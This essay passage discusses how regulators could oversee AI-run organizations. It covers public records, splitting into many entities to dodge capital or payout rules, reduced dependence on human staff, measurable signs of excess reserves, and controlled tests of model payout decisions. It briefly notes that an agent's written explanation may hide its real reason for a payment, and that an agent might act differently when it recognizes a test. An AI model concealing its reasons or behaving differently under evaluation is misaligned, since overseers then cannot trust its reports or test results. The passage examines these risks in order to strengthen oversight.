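An AI-run organization could be much easier to inspect than a church or a university. According to Schäfer, Andon Labs publishes Andon Market's finances, the models it uses and the instructions it gives them. A regulator with access to the full records could compare each payment with those instructions. An agent's written explanation may not reveal its real reason for a payment, but bank records would show where the money went.

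Access to records helps only if someone reads them. Charity regulators already have few staff, and Delaware's draft would keep many records from the public, as Quinn reported.

The number of organizations could also grow very quickly. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners can divide a business among many of them, each with little money of its own. Rules that require each entity to hold a minimum amount of capital then become ineffective. Many entities may also run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm in all of them at once. Zucca proposes adding up liability across entities under common control and making developers pay for defects in their models (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

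Zucca worries about entities that hold too little money to pay for the harm they cause. Splitting could also hide the accumulation of too much money, as it did when Ensign Peak divided its shares among shell companies. If the founder in the example split the $10 million equally among 100 companies that paid nothing out, each would have just under $3 million after 50 years at the 7 percent return. A payout rule that applied only above $5 million would apply to none of them, although together they would hold $295 million.

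Shared models could also help an overseer. If 100 companies run on the same model with the same instructions, the overseer can learn something about the rest by testing one.

### Whether the organization still needs people

Even an organization without owners usually needs staff, customers or donors, which gives them some influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence is a large part of why institutions serve human interests at all. People influence the economy deliberately, for example through boycotts and strikes, but they also have influence because companies need workers and customers. About 60 percent of US output goes to workers. If AI did most of the work, workers would lose much of that income and have less to spend as customers.

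Savings already make a nonprofit less dependent on its donors, and AI could make it less dependent on its staff. At Andon Market, Luna wanted customers to ask for prices by telephone, but the human workers put up price tags anyway, a correction that a shop without workers would not have had.

Kulveit and colleagues make a forecast about the whole economy, and it is less certain for a single organization. People could keep their influence as owners, voters and taxpayers even if they no longer worked. Staff have also been a weak check on savings, since an organization can replace those who object, as Ensign Peak did. Replacing staff with AI would remove a useful check on an organization's daily conduct, but that check may have done little to limit its wealth.

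### Signs an overseer could measure

An overseer can start by comparing reserves with what the organization says it needs. Suppose the organization in the example costs $1 million a year to run, says it needs three years of reserves, and starts with ten. At a 7 percent return with no payouts, it would have about 20 years of reserves after a decade, so the overseer could notice the excess well before 50 years had passed.

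Payouts that fall after losses but barely recover after gains are another warning sign. Suppose a $100 million fund that pays out $5 million a year loses 10 percent and later regains all of it. If the organization cuts its payout by 9 percent after the loss and raises it by only about 2 percent after the gain, the payout ends up about 7 percent lower. After five such cycles, it would be about $3.5 million. Brown and colleagues found responses of roughly this size at universities within a single year, though universities may catch up later.

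Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so the overseer needs a further check:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves far exceed stated needs | Income is risky, or a large project is coming | Does the project start on time? |
| The target for reserves rises whenever the organization gets close to it | Costs or risks have grown | Have similar organizations raised their targets? |
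| Payouts fall after losses and don't recover after gains | The loss looked permanent and the gain temporary | Do payouts recover if the gain lasts? |
| Payouts go to related organizations | Separate organizations limit legal risk | How much reaches unrelated recipients? |
| Computing takes a growing share of spending | The organization is doing more work | Has its output grown as well? |

An overseer of an AI-run organization could also try an experiment that is impossible with a university. She could give copies of the same model identical instructions but different imaginary financial accounts, some showing a large gain and others a large loss, and compare the payouts they choose. Andon Labs already tests how models run a simulated vending business over a simulated year. But an agent might behave differently if it recognized the test, so the overseer would need to compare the results with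 what the organization does with real money.
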